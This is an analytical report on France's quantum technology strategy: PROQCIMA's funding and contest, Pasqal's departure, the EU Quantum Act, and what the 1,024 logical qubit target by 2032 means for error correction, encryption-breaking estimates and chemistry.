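### PROQCIMA

The best-known part of the strategy is PROQCIMA. The defence ministry launched it on 6 March 2024, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Lancement du programme Proqcima et notification d'accords-cadres* (2024). The day before, its procurement agency had notified framework agreements to five young French companies:

- Alice & Bob, which builds qubits from superconducting circuits
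- C12, which uses carbon nanotubes
- Pasqal, which uses single atoms
- Quandela, which uses particles of light
- Quobly, which uses silicon chips

A framework agreement sets the terms on which a public buyer can place orders later, up to a maximum. The maximum for PROQCIMA was €500 million, with support from France 2030. The ministry does not have to order that much, although press reports often describe the sum as money France has invested. *Pasqal pépite du quantique éjecté d'un programme militaire* (chabl, 2026), a post on the ABC Bourse stock-market forum, reposts a news report that puts the first round of funding at €60 million. Split equally, that would be €12 million for each company.

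The ministry runs the programme as a contest with three stages: proof of concept, maturation and industrialisation. It will keep the three best companies after four years and the best two after eight. Counting from the launch, those decisions fall in March 2028 and March 2032. The programme is to last at least ten years.

The government said in 2024 that the scientific and industrial uncertainties were too great for an irreversible choice between technologies. It also said that companies could overcome the obstacles only with heavy investment. Paying five firms for the early, cheaper work and then dropping the weaker ones is a reasonable response. But it assumes that officials can tell after four years which technology will do best after ten, and they might drop one that develops slowly but would have produced a better machine.

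At first the ministry wanted two prototypes with 128 logical qubits each by 2032. A logical qubit is a reliable qubit built from many error-prone physical qubits. In May 2026 the government raised the goal to 1,024 and said it would double the defence contracts for the next two phases, which run from 2026 to 2030.

It did not publish the amount before or after doubling. If the €60 million counts towards the €500 million, the ministry had at most €440 million left for all the later stages, so doubling the next two would add about €440 million at most. The increase would probably be much smaller, because part of the original money was for the years after 2030.

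The ministry does not appear to have published any of the enlarged contracts by early December 2026.

### Why the totals do not add up

Officials and journalists have used at least seven figures for French quantum funding:

| Figure | Given by | What it includes | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.8 billion | Government | Public and private money in the 2021 plan | Who provided the private part |
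| €1.065 billion | Government | Public money in the 2021 plan | How much came from existing budgets |
| €650 million | Institut Montaigne | The part of that public money the state could direct freely | Whether the government draws the same line |
| €2.3 billion | AFP | Money committed from 2021 to May 2026, including defence | Whether it includes private money |
| €1 billion | Government | New money from France 2030 for 2026–2030 | How it divides among its uses |
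| €1.7 billion | Government | All public money, old and new | Why it is not more than €2 billion |
| Over €3 billion | Government | Public and private money up to 2030 | How much of the private money is new |

The government's total of €1.7 billion looks too low. The government says in the same release that the first plan had more than €1 billion of public money, so another €1 billion should bring the total to more than €2 billion. To reach €1.7 billion, it must have counted only about €700 million from the first plan. Institut Montaigne's figure of €650 million would fit, since it brings the total to €1.65 billion before rounding. The government may therefore have left out the less flexible part of the first plan's money, but it has not said so.

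The €2.3 billion figure looks too high. Fontemaggi, writing for AFP, described it as funding that France had already committed to quantum research, including in the defence industry. It equals the €1.8 billion of the first plan plus PROQCIMA's maximum of €500 million. If it was calculated that way, it combines public and private money and includes PROQCIMA's full maximum as if it had all been committed. It may also count some money twice, because France 2030 supports PROQCIMA. No document confirms this explanation.

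The government could reach its total of "over €3 billion" with little or no new private investment, though it may well hope for much more. Adding the new €1 billion to the €1.8 billion of the first plan gives €2.8 billion, so companies and other funders would need to contribute only another €200 million to reach €3 billion. That would be 20 cents for each new public euro, compared with about 69 cents in the first plan. If the starting point is AFP's €2.3 billion instead, the new public money alone brings the total to €3.3 billion.

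Whether the pledge speeds up public spending also depends on the starting figure. Spread over the five years from 2026 to 2030, €1 billion is €200 million a year. The first plan's €1.065 billion, over the five years before the update, comes to about €213 million a year, so by that measure the pace is much the same. Compared with the €650 million that the state could direct freely, or €130 million a year, the new money is an increase of about half.

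### What the new billion is for

The government has not divided the €1 billion among its six headings, but a comparison with the aims of 2021 shows how its priorities have changed:

| Subject | 2021 strategy | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | One aim | Three headings: hardware, software, research |
| Sensors | Separate aim | One heading, shared with communications |
| Communications | Separate aim | One heading, shared with sensors |
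| Post-quantum cryptography | Separate aim | No heading |
| Enabling technologies | Separate aim | No heading |
| Training and recruitment | No separate aim | One heading |
| European cooperation | No separate aim | One heading |

Computing has gone from one in five aims to half of the headings, not counting PROQCIMA's larger contracts. Post-quantum cryptography is oddly absent, even though the government justified the plan partly by the threat to encryption. It may intend to fund that work under another heading or from another budget. The same is probably true of enabling technologies, since quantum hardware depends on them.

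The hardware money is meant to help companies improve their machines and move towards production. The software money covers programs for users and the layer that translates those programs into instructions for a particular machine. This layer matters in France because the five PROQCIMA companies build very different computers. Without common software, a laboratory that wrote a program for Pasqal's computer, which uses atoms, would have to write it again for Quandela's, which uses light.

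The defence ministry announced a quantum software project on 24 September 2026. *Thales, Bull et le CEA vont écrire le logiciel des ordinateurs quantiques* (Boero, 2026) reports that the three organisations will spend five years developing Aliquante, a French platform for programming quantum computers that can also handle classified data. Aliquante fits the software heading, but that doesn't establish that the new €1 billion pays for it.

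Research on computing includes both fundamental and applied work. On training, the government can build on the first plan's goal of training more than 5,000 people, from technicians to doctoral graduates. The government had also made it easier for foreign specialists to get visas. Under the European heading, France asks for joint purchases of computers, common technology roadmaps and pilot lines for quantum chips.

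### Buying machines instead of giving grants

Almost all French chip subsidies are grants. For quantum computers, the government says it will make full use of public purchasing and buy shares in the companies to speed up industrial production and attract private investors.

A grant covers part of a company's costs and lets the company keep what it develops, whereas a purchase gives the state a machine or a specified piece of research. Suppose a start-up needs €20 million to develop and build a computer. If the state gives it a grant for half the cost, the start-up has to find the other €10 million and then a customer. If the state orders the computer for €20 million, it pays twice as much, but public researchers get a computer and the start-up gets revenue. The start-up can also show investors that a customer has tested and accepted the machine.

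An order has other advantages for the government. If a public body pays what an ordinary buyer would pay, the purchase is not state aid under EU law, so the company avoids the years of examination that an IPCEI involves. The buyer can set performance requirements and withhold payment if the machine doesn't meet them. A defence ministry can also impose security conditions on its suppliers, which became important for Pasqal later in the year.

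Purchasing also makes it less important whether a company would have gone ahead without public money, the question the October audit raised. A grant to a company that would have gone ahead anyway is wasted, but the state still gets a computer when it places an order.

PROQCIMA is closer to a grant than an ordinary purchase is. The ministry is paying for research long before a finished machine exists, so if a company fails, the state loses its money much as it would with a grant. The state can limit its losses by stopping its orders after any stage.

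The main weakness of purchasing is that nobody knows what a fair price is, because few customers are buying and every machine is different. A quantum computer may also be out of date within a few years. And a company that sells only to the state hasn't shown that anyone else wants its product.

### The machines at the TGCC

France has acquired three quantum computers for the TGCC through HQI, a programme within the national strategy that connects them to conventional supercomputers:

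| Machine | Maker | Type | Status in December 2026 | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | Pasqal | 100 atoms | Inaugurated 13 November 2025 | HQI and EuroHPC |
| Lucy | Quandela | Light | Inaugurated 14 April 2026 | EuroHPC and France 2030 |
| Kity | Alice & Bob | 18 cat qubits | Contract signed 17 June 2026; open to users from 2027 | HQI alone |

According to CEA's *Quantum Computing*, Ruby has a twin, Jade, at Jülich in Germany. Both came out of one European project. Lucy is also partly German, since its cooling system comes from the company attocube, according to GENCI's *Newsletter numéro 4* (2026). GENCI (2026) called Lucy the world's most powerful light-based quantum computer, while the government claimed only that it was the most powerful in Europe.

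Kity is the only purchase that followed the pledge. GENCI signed the contract with Alice & Bob at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, less than four weeks after Macron's speech. The Quantum Insider's *France Acquires Alice & Bob Cat-Qubit Quantum Computer for National Research Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces their announcement, which gives no price. GENCI chose the machine through a negotiated procedure, in which a public buyer discusses terms with suppliers instead of just comparing sealed bids.

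Eighteen qubits are too few for useful calculations. GENCI bought the machine so that researchers could practise correcting errors, which every large quantum computer will have to do. Cat qubits are suited to this because their design suppresses one of the two main types of error. Researchers in universities and companies will be able to use Kity for free if their research is open. Free access will help them learn, but it also means that heavy use won't prove there is a commercial market.

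The contract probably doesn't use any of the new €1 billion, because HQI already existed and the government had counted Kity among the achievements of the first five years before GENCI signed the contract. CEA's *La France acquiert auprès d'Alice & Bob un premier calculateur quantique* (2026) nevertheless presents the purchase as following on from Macron's announcement.

In September the CEA and Alice & Bob formed a partnership to connect the company's technology to French supercomputers and look for early industrial uses (Boero, 2026, *Alice & Bob et le CEA main dans la main*).

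### Investors and the departure of Pasqal

Private investors have put far more into the leading companies than PROQCIMA's first round did. Alice & Bob raised €100 million in January 2025. Quandela raised €130 million in a round reported on 2 December 2026, more than ten times what each company would have received from PROQCIMA's first round if the money had been split equally. According to *Le Français Quandela mise sur la lumière et lève 130 millions d'euros* (Boero, 2026), the company wants to greatly increase component production and have industrial machines by 2033, a year after the ministry's deadline for prototypes.

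Alice & Bob's round was partly public, since the investors included the Fonds Innovation Défense, a defence fund that Bpifrance manages for the state, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Quantique* (2025). The company has also won France 2030 innovation prizes, holds a PROQCIMA agreement and has sold a computer to GENCI. The state is therefore its sponsor, shareholder and customer. These roles can support one another, since a public order makes the state's shareholding more valuable, but they also make it harder for officials to judge the company impartially in a contest with three others.

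Foreign investment is more sensitive. The May edition of The Quantum Insider's *French National Quantum Update* (2026) reported that Nvidia's venture capital arm joined the same round in May 2026. Alice & Bob stayed in PROQCIMA. Pasqal went further by merging with a company already listed in New York, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq at the end of August.

On 5 October Pasqal announced that it was leaving PROQCIMA to concentrate on commercial applications. According to the report that chabl reposted, the French newspaper *La Tribune* said instead that the defence ministry had removed Pasqal, with the support of the president's and prime minister's offices, because it feared that an American listing would weaken French control over the technology and its patents. The state had reportedly warned the company early in the year.

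If the warning was that early, the government already knew of the problem on 22 May, when it announced the doubling of PROQCIMA's contracts and still named Pasqal among the five. The sums involved help explain the company's choice, since a few tens of millions of euros in defence contracts over several years would not have replaced access to American investors.

Pasqal's departure leaves four companies in the contest. Unless the ministry adds another or changes the rules, it will need to eliminate one company in 2028 instead of two. The state also loses one of its more advanced options, because Pasqal was the first of the five to have a machine at the TGCC. Ruby will presumably keep running there for researchers.

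Pasqal's case shows that the government's aims for these companies can conflict. The government wants public orders to attract private capital, but the deepest market for that capital is in the United States, and a company that goes there may lose its public orders.

### Cooperation with Germany

France and Germany agreed on a technology agenda in August 2025. On 12 May 2026, ten days before Macron's speech, the German ambassador hosted a reception in Paris for more than a hundred people from companies, research bodies and both governments. Eight organisations signed a declaration of intent, which CEA's *French and German partners strengthen cooperation on quantum technologies* (2026) describes. The signatories were the CEA, CNRS, Inria, Quandela and Le Lab Quantique from France; Fraunhofer and the industrial consortium QUTAC from Germany; and the European Champions Alliance.

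They promised to develop industrial uses, compare technologies, bring companies and policymakers together, and publicise successes. They named no sum of money and did not commit to buying anything. The comparison of technologies may be the most valuable part, because a hospital or chemical company can't easily choose between a computer with 100 atoms and one with 18 cat qubits. For now, Ruby and Jade are a more concrete result of Franco-German work than the declaration.

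### The EU's Quantum Act

The European Commission had planned to propose a Quantum Act in the second quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Quantum Act*. It proposed the act on 25 November. The Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* lists three purposes: supporting research, bringing quantum technology into use, and protecting supply chains and digital systems.

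Under the proposal, a new Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would bring national and EU programmes together around shared priorities. EuroHPC, which bought Lucy, would run it. Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, lists the main tools: contests to solve engineering problems, shared testing facilities, a few innovation hubs and at least one acceleration centre in every member state. The Commission could also label market-ready projects "strategic", giving them easier access to EU funding for production.

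#### The €50 billion

Some headlines, including that of Euronews, presented the plan as €50 billion for quantum technology. Very little of that is money the EU has decided to spend:

| Item | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum Act | No fixed budget | Funding depends on the next long-term EU budget |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Target of up to €50 billion | Not yet set up; shared with other technologies |
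| Six programmes to manufacture quantum components | Nearly €300 million | Already launched, separately from the Act |

The Quantum Act sets aside no money for research or companies. The Commission said future funding depends on decisions about the EU's next long-term budget, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

The proposed Sovereign Tech Equity Fund might reach €50 billion. It would buy shares in companies, and the Commission wants to set it up with the European Investment Bank Group, member states and other partners. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) traces the figure to the *Financial Times* and Reuters and notes that no official amount exists. Quantum companies would share the fund with others, including AI companies (Stanciuc, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, 2026). GeekRadar's *Europe's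 Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) makes the same point and adds that access to a test facility and a first public customer may help a start-up more in the near term.

Nobody has settled how much of the fund would come from the EU budget, governments and private investors. Until they do, the only safe assumption is that it contains no new EU money. Gerke reports in *Sovereign Technology Equity Fund* that the plan could fail for lack of budget financing, so even the public share is in doubt.

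The nearly €300 million for components is smaller but more definite. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'Europe s'attaque à six chantiers pour devenir une puissance quantique* (2026) describes six programmes for the series production of quantum computer parts. They partly meet one of France's requests, which was for pilot lines for quantum chips.

#### Whom public bodies could buy from

France did better on the "European preference". According to Stanciuc, public bodies would be able to buy quantum technology only from EU-controlled companies or from approved partners in countries that have an agreement with the EU. The rule would extend to subcontractors, and the Commission could require certain critical parts to come from EU-controlled suppliers. But in *EU unveils Quantum Act to turn Europe's research lead into industry*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on the same day that the law would reserve "some"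 public contracts, and Le Monde Informatique also refers only to certain contracts.

A company would count as EU-controlled if no foreign government, company or citizen controlled it. A minority shareholder such as Nvidia would not necessarily disqualify Alice & Bob. Pasqal might also qualify, because a company can list its shares in New York without a single foreign investor gaining control. If *La Tribune*'s account is right, the French defence ministry has applied a stricter test to Pasqal than the EU would.

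The Commission also wants fewer, larger companies. *Quantum Act européen* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that officials called for consolidation in the sector at a meeting in the European Parliament in early September. Under PROQCIMA, by contrast, France pays several rivals to avoid choosing too early. DG Trésor has warned that mergers could eventually lock customers in and make it harder for new companies to enter the market, as has happened with AI chips. The two approaches could be compatible if European companies merge only once it is clearer which technologies will succeed.

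#### What became of joint purchasing

The Commission did not announce the large joint order of quantum computers that France had asked for, and it could hardly have placed one without a budget. Its proposal would give France a restriction on foreign suppliers, a common strategy and an organisation, EuroHPC, that has experience of buying machines for several countries. The proposal would also help start-ups reach public customers.

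Orders matter more to French manufacturers than any of this, because a rule against foreign suppliers does little for them if public bodies aren't buying. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the law, and the next EU budget begins in 2028. Until then, large joint orders would have to be funded from EuroHPC's existing budget or by governments that agree to pay together. France was the only country that paid for Kity, the machine it bought in June.

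## The target of 1,024 logical qubits by 2032

In March 2024, France set PROQCIMA's original target of two prototypes with 128 logical qubits each in 2032. The Ministère des Armées also set a goal of 2,048 logical qubits for the industrial products that would follow them, which the French government dated to 2035. Some English-language accounts give 2030 for the 128 qubits, possibly because the translated release in The Quantum Insider's *France 2030 progress update* (2024) contains both 2030 and 2032. The French original has only 2032.

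In May 2026 the French government raised the prototype target eightfold, to 1,024 logical qubits "as early as 2032", and did not mention 2035. The old plan called for 128 by 2032 and 2,048 by 2035. If companies had doubled their qubit counts at a steady pace between those dates, they would have passed 1,024 in 2034, so the government has in effect brought its timetable forward by about two years.

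None of these releases gives an error rate, so the target could describe a machine that can break encryption or one that can barely calculate.

### Why physical qubits fail

A physical qubit stores information in a delicate physical state, such as the energy level of an atom or the oscillation of a tiny circuit. Heat, stray fields and slightly inaccurate control pulses disturb that state and can cause bit-flips, which swap 0 and 1, or phase-flips, which keep the proportions of 0 and 1 the same but change how they combine. Phase-flips are just as damaging because quantum algorithms work by making those combinations reinforce or cancel each other.

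Gates (basic operations) that act on two qubits at once are a common source of errors. In a simulation by Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, 2026), they account for 43% of the error budget on Helios, a Quantinuum machine that uses electrically charged atoms (ions) as qubits. Another 36% comes from ions losing information while they wait or move.

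A good physical qubit fails about once in a thousand operations. At that rate, a computer can run programs of a few thousand operations, but breaking the widely used RSA encryption takes billions (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*). Better hardware alone won't close that gap.

### Finding errors without reading the data

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits because, as Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains, nobody can copy a qubit whose state is unknown, and measuring it destroys the combination of 0 and 1. Engineers instead spread one qubit's information over a group of qubits and measure only how they relate to each other.

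The simplest code uses three qubits. It represents a logical 0 as 000 and a logical 1 as 111, so a combination of 0 and 1 becomes the same combination of 000 and 111. Additional check qubits then record whether neighbours agree:

| Which qubit flipped | Do qubits 1 and 2 agree? | Do qubits 2 and 3 agree? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |

The answers show where the error is, but they are the same whether the group started as 000 or 111, so they reveal nothing about the data and the combination stays intact. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, works out the correction from the pattern of answers.

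This code fails if two qubits flip at once. If qubits 1 and 2 both flip, the checks give the same result as a single flip on qubit 3, so the decoder flips qubit 3 too, leaving all three flipped. The code also can't detect phase-flips.

The surface code, the best-studied remedy, arranges qubits in a flat grid and alternates two kinds of check, one for each type of error. Its smallest error-correcting version has nine data qubits and eight check qubits. Check qubits also fail, so the machine repeats the checks constantly, and the decoder searches the results of many rounds for patterns.

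A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without setting off any check. The code can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, so it takes at least (d + 1)/2 of them to cause a logical error. The nine-qubit grid has a distance of 3.

### The threshold and the cost of 1,024 logical qubits

Increasing the distance means adding more qubits, each of which can fail. Whether this helps depends on the physical error rate, p. Below a certain threshold, p_th, the extra protection outweighs the extra failures and a larger code makes fewer logical errors. Above it, a larger code does worse. For the surface code, engineers use these approximations:

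- Logical error rate per round ≈ 0.1 × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)
- Physical qubits per logical qubit = 2d² − 1

Suppose physical qubits fail 0.1% of the time and the threshold is 1%. The ratio is 0.1, so each increase of 2 in the code distance makes logical errors ten times rarer. At distance 25 the exponent is 13, which gives an error rate of 0.1 × 0.1¹³, or 10⁻¹⁴. Each logical qubit takes 2 × 25² − 1 = 1,249 physical qubits, so 1,024 logical qubits take about 1.3 million.

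| Distance | Logical error rate per round | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 1,024 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 17 | 17,408 |
| 7 | 10⁻⁵ | 97 | 99,328 |
| 11 | 10⁻⁷ | 241 | 246,784 |
| 15 | 10⁻⁹ | 449 | 459,776 |
| 25 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1,249 | 1,278,976 |

These totals cover only stored data. A real machine also needs space to move information around and "factories" to prepare magic states, special qubit states that a surface code needs for some operations. One such operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips a qubit only if two others are both 1. Researchers often measure the length of a quantum program in Toffoli gates because they require so many resources.

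The number of physical qubits needed also rises steeply with the physical error rate. At 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the code needs a distance of 37 to reach 10⁻¹⁴, and the total is 2.8 million physical qubits. At 0.5%, it needs a distance of 87 and 15.5 million physical qubits. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) found the same problem in estimates for breaking RSA. With error rates measured on superconducting machines, the median requirement was about 4.6 times the conventional figure, and the top of the 90% range was forty times the bottom.

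### What the target leaves out

A company could build 1,024 logical qubits from 17,000 physical qubits or from 1.3 million, and both machines would match the government's description. The smaller machine would have about one logical error in every round of checks, while the larger would have one in nearly 100 billion rounds, or about one every 27 hours at a million rounds per second.

Some companies use the term "logical qubit" even more loosely. The American firm Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms with a distance-2 code, which can detect errors but not correct them, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. In May 2026, the French company Pasqal documented two logical qubits, which Ezratty, in Opinions Libres, called "a modest start". Each is made of two atoms and detects only one type of error, and the researchers discard the affected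 runs.

A company could make 1,024 such qubits from 2,048 atoms, but discarding runs that raise an alarm works only for small experiments, not for large computers. If each qubit had a 1% chance of raising an alarm during a calculation, only about one run in 30,000 would finish without one.

The industry has begun to look for a stricter definition of a logical qubit. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab proposed four conditions for calling one scalable, and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applied them to ten published studies. PROQCIMA's contracts may contain similar conditions. If so, the ministry would do well to publish them, because outsiders can't otherwise judge whether the programme has succeeded.

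### The five French approaches

The five companies that joined PROQCIMA in 2024 are trying to reduce the cost of error correction in different ways:

| Company | Physical qubit | How it hopes to reduce the cost | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice & Bob | Superconducting cat qubit | Suppress bit-flips in the hardware and use codes mainly for phase-flips | Bit-flip time of 33 to 60 minutes |
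| Pasqal (left in October 2026) | Single atom in a laser trap | Move atoms around to use more compact codes | Two logical qubits that detect one type of error |
| Quandela | Quantum dot, a tiny light source | Connect qubits with photons instead of wires | Lucy in service; design for a larger machine |
| Quobly | Electron spin in silicon | Mass-produce small qubits in existing chip factories | No logical qubit announced |
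| C12 | Electron spin in a carbon nanotube | Use very pure material to make errors rarer | Roadmap; no logical qubit announced |

#### Alice & Bob

Alice & Bob has published the most detailed plan. Its cat qubits store 0 and 1 as two opposite oscillations of an electromagnetic field in a circuit. Adding photons to the field makes bit-flips exponentially rarer, while phase-flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit-flips become rare enough, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase-flips, and a single row of qubits can replace the surface code's grid. At distance 25, the row needs 49 qubits (25 data qubits and 24 check qubits), compared with 1,249 for the surface code.

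The company has made progress on bit-flips. In September 2025 it measured a bit-flip time of 33 to 60 minutes, up from the previous record of about seven minutes, according to Quantum Computing Report. These results are preliminary, as The Quantum Insider noted in the title of *Alice & Bob’s Preliminary Results Vastly Surpass Previous Bit-Flip Time Record* (2025).

Phase-flips are a bigger problem. In the same experiment the phase-flip time was 420 nanoseconds. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for Alice & Bob, assume in their designs that a round of checks takes one microsecond, so a qubit's phase would be almost random by the end of a single round. A basic operation in the experiment had an error of about 6%, while the designs assume phase-flip errors of 0.05%. Operating a cat qubit with fewer photons reduces phase-flips but makes bit-flips more common, so the company has to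 show low rates of both at once.

Bit-flip protection may not keep improving either. *Bit flips, saturation, and quantum chaos in dissipative cat qubits* (2026), which has a co-author at Alice & Bob, describes experiments in which the bit-flip rate stopped falling as researchers added photons. According to the paper, this saturation limits how useful cat qubits can be as efficient logical qubits. Understanding the cause may help the company avoid it, and the 2025 result suggests that design makes a large difference.

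#### The other four companies

A machine can move atoms held in laser traps next to each other instead of relying on fixed wiring, so it can use error-correcting codes whose checks connect distant qubits. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic 2026) describes one such code, designed by researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic, that stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits. In simulations, it failed twice in 15 billion logical operations. At the same five data qubits per logical qubit, 1,024 logical qubits would need about 5,100 data qubits, plus check qubits, but nobody has yet built such a machine. Pasqal could pursue this approach outside PROQCIMA.

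Quandela's design stores data in quantum dots and uses the photons they emit to perform gates between the dots. The main difficulty is that photons get lost. In May 2026, Quandela and the German company Walrus Computing estimated that simulating a standard model of electrons in a material with this design would take 1.3 million quantum dots and two hours. Ezratty considered the hardware assumptions reasonable. By this estimate, using photons may not greatly reduce the number of physical qubits needed, and Quandela's case depends more on whether it can manufacture and connect very large numbers of them.

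Quobly is also relying on manufacturing. A silicon spin qubit is about as small as a transistor, so a chip could hold millions, and the company can use factory methods that France has supported for decades. C12 hopes to need fewer qubits by making each one better, using carbon-12 atoms because they have no magnetism to disturb the electron. Ezratty covered C12's roadmap in Opinions Libres' *Actualités quantiques d'avril 2026* (2026). As of December 2026, neither company appears to have demonstrated a logical qubit, and six years is a short time to go from single qubits to a thousand logical ones.

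### The best results elsewhere

The leading quantum computers abroad already make fewer errors when they use larger error-correcting codes. In 2024 Google built a distance-7 logical qubit from 101 superconducting qubits, with an error rate of about 0.14% per round of error correction. Each step up in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14.

Quantinuum did much better in October 2026. Lavasani and colleagues used a color code, a relative of the surface code with fewer qubits for the same distance:

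| Distance | Ions | Logical error rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Errors fell about twelvefold with each step. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds. The experiment mainly tested memory, which is easier than calculation. The team tested logical gates up to distance 5, where the error was about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per gate. Helios has too few ions to test two distance-7 qubits together.

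The size of each step strongly affects how many physical qubits a large machine needs. If Google's factor of 2.14 held, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ would take a distance of about 75 and more than 11 million physical qubits for 1,024 logical ones. At Quantinuum's factor of twelve, it would take a distance of about 23 and around 800,000 ions, compared with the 98 in Helios.

Quantinuum is also working on more compact codes. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, put two logical qubits in one block and measured an error of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per logical qubit per round. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) reports connecting two distance-3 logical qubits on a superconducting chip and running a small algorithm on them.

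The highest counts of logical qubits are 48 on Helios and 96 in a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). Helios has 98 ions, or about two for each logical qubit, so each has far less protection from errors than a logical qubit made from 73 ions. No laboratory has yet combined a large number of logical qubits with very low error rates, which a useful version of the French target would require.

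### Breaking encryption

The ministry named cryptography among the military applications of quantum technology. Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, would let a large quantum computer break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two common cryptographic systems.

A machine with 1,024 good logical qubits would be slightly too small for the latest published designs for breaking common encryption. Pappalardo and colleagues' design for breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys needs 1,433 logical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs for breaking a common 256-bit elliptic curve, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and a shorter one with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The 2035 target of 2,048 logical qubits would be enough for any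 of these designs, unlike the original target of 128, which was far too small.

The number of physical qubits depends on the hardware:

| Task | Superconducting, surface code | Neutral atoms | Cat qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | 67,000–102,000 | 22,593 |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 19,000–26,000 | 29,588 |

Craig Gidney of Google published the first RSA figure in 2025. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists an earlier estimate of about 20 million qubits. Gidney's method saves qubits partly through a newer form of arithmetic that works with small remainders instead of one very large number. The atom figures come from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), and the cat-qubit figures come from Pappalardo and colleagues.

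The cat-qubit design would take 3.14 days to break an RSA key, because each attempt lasts almost eight hours and succeeds about one time in ten. It assumes no bit-flips occur during the calculation, which requires a bit-flip time of about 100 years. If the bit-flip time is an hour, close to what Alice & Bob has measured, the machine needs another layer of error correction and about 45,000 cat qubits. The phase-flip error rate would still have to fall to the assumed 0.05%.

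The RSA calculation also shows how low the logical qubits' error rate must be. An eight-hour attempt running a million rounds per second takes about 28 billion rounds. With 1,433 logical qubits, there are 40 trillion opportunities for an error. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ would therefore cause about 0.4 errors per attempt, while Quantinuum's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would cause about 200 million.

Babbush and colleagues also distinguish fast machines, such as those using superconducting, silicon or photonic qubits, from slower ones that use atoms or ions. A fast machine could break an elliptic-curve key in minutes, quickly enough to intercept a Bitcoin payment before the network records it. Three of the companies still in PROQCIMA, Alice & Bob, Quandela and Quobly, are building fast machines.

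The estimated requirements for breaking elliptic-curve and RSA encryption have fallen rapidly without any change in hardware. In 2017 the best elliptic-curve estimate was 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites estimates that trade qubits against gates, ranging from about 25 to 28 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits, or roughly 9,000 times fewer gates. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a complete RSA circuit that was redesigned with a language model and checked by computer. By 2032, one of these attacks may fit into 1,024 logical qubits.

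### Chemistry and materials

The usual test problem in chemistry is FeMoco, a cluster of iron and molybdenum atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists want to know its ground-state energy, the lowest energy its electrons can have, as a step towards understanding the reaction.

Simulating FeMoco is the best argument for raising the target. According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), an older algorithm needs only 111 logical qubits but about 10¹⁵ resource-intensive gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, a machine with 128 logical qubits would take more than 300 years to run it. A newer algorithm needs 1,137 logical qubits but only 340 million gates, which would take less than an hour at the same speed. A machine with 1,024 logical qubits would fall about 10% short of the newer algorithm's requirement, but it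 would be much closer to being useful than one with 128.

In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues at Alice & Bob estimate that 6,808 cat qubits could solve the smaller standard model of FeMoco in 23.6 hours, again assuming very rare bit-flips. But ordinary computers could already solve that model in 2019. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) extended this to the larger model, although the method relies on extrapolation and has no formal error bound. Kroell and colleagues therefore treat FeMoco only as a benchmark for comparing quantum designs.

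Cost is another obstacle. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compares classical and quantum methods on seven molecular models. It estimates that the quantum machines would need 1.3 million to 6.1 million physical qubits by a basic count, and up to 18 million by a more detailed one. Even at an optimistic $7,000 per hour for the whole quantum computer, classical methods were cheaper for six of the seven models. For the seventh, FeMoco, whether quantum or classical was cheaper depended on the classical method and how the researchers extrapolated from it.

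One ruthenium catalyst model took about 148 processor-core hours on an ordinary computer, which would cost about $7 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. The quantum computer would need a full day and cost $168,000 at $7,000 an hour. To justify its cost, a quantum computer has to work on problems that are much harder for ordinary machines, and those usually need more logical qubits. The Académie des technologies, a French advisory body, puts early estimates for industrial problems at several thousand logical qubits, often with very long running times.

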